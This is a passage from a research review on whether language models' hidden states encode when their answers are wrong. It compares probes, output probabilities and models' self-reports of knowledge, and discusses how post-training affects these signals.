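For the other five models, the text classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA. But on the four unfamiliar sets other than GSM8K, the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across all six models, so the hidden states contained useful information that the text classifier had not learned. This information may still reflect how hard a question is, for example through how famous a person or city is. Using one model's hidden states to predict another model's errors would help settle this, because a signal of general difficulty should predict both models' errors about equally well.

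The failure on GSM8K fits a wider pattern. Cohen and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for most pairs of datasets, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result. A model may have separate signals about its errors, and post-training could preserve some and damage others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not test both the base and chat versions of any model, so their results on unfamiliar subjects can't show whether post-training had this effect.

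Comparing several answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's written solutions to mathematics problems. On 200 new problems, the probe distinguished right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.676 for the probability of the solution and 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

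They then sampled several solutions to each problem. When a problem had both right and wrong solutions, the probe tended to give the wrong ones higher error scores, though the difference was small for one of the four models tested. Across six tests with 3 to 12 solutions per problem, choosing the solution with the lowest error score was right only about 1.5 percentage points more often than choosing at random. Most of the probe's high AUROC probably came from separating easy problems from hard ones.

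*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with a different kind of control. A probe predicted whether the model would be right before it had stated an answer, with an AUROC of 0.758. A separate language model trained to make the same prediction from the visible text alone reached 0.770. The probe still had some signal for distinguishing between two answers to the same question.

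### From hidden states to probabilities and reports

Output probabilities can get worse at ranking answers even when the hidden states lose little. Yeom and colleagues measured how well the probability of the generated answer separated right from wrong answers on 3,000 short factual questions. The instruct model had a lower AUROC than the base model in all five Llama and Qwen2.5 pairs they tested. AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.740 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.776 to 0.705 for Qwen2.5 72B, although accuracy rose slightly. The other three drops were below 0.03 and may be partly due to chance. Grading by text matching may also have contributed.

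Yeom and colleagues report another figure that looks much better for chat models, an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.999 on multiple-choice questions. It uses the probability of the correct option, which can't serve as a confidence score because a user would need the answer key to know which option is correct.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a clearer example of a difference between a model's output and its hidden states, though on a different task. During reinforcement learning on code, an Olmo 3 model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%. A probe for the same information in the hidden states, refitted as training went on, showed no clear decline. The model apparently got worse at using information it still represented.

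Du and colleagues tested whether the truth signal affects what the model writes, since a signal may be readable in the hidden states and still have no effect. Adding the truth direction to the hidden states could flip the model's reply between "TRUE" and "FALSE", so the signal does influence the output on that task. In the instruct model, the base model's direction worked about as well as the instruct model's own.

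Yuan and colleagues tried to use their error signal to correct mistakes and mostly failed. Removing the signal from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and mixing in hidden states from a correct solution reduced one model's accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors without causing them. But these experiments measured accuracy, and the signal might still affect a model's confidence in its answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a hint of this, since the probe had usually given a very low score to questions that models answered with "I don't know".

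In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) directly tested a model's reports about its own knowledge by asking it a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They measured how well the two matched with a version of d′. The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model claimed to know the answer, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for wrongly answered questions. If the underlying scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a d′ of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56 and a d′ of 1 to about 0.76.

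| Model | d′ | d′ after training on reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | – |

The small chat models' reports poorly predicted their errors until Park and colleagues trained the models with a reward for both right answers and accurate reports. The reports also improved for invented facts that a model had learned before this training, even though it had not practiced reporting on them. The model had therefore learned more than which trivia questions were hard, and it could probably draw on information that its earlier reports did not reflect. Park and colleagues tested no base models, so it is unclear whether chat training had weakened the reports or the models had never developed the ability to report accurately.
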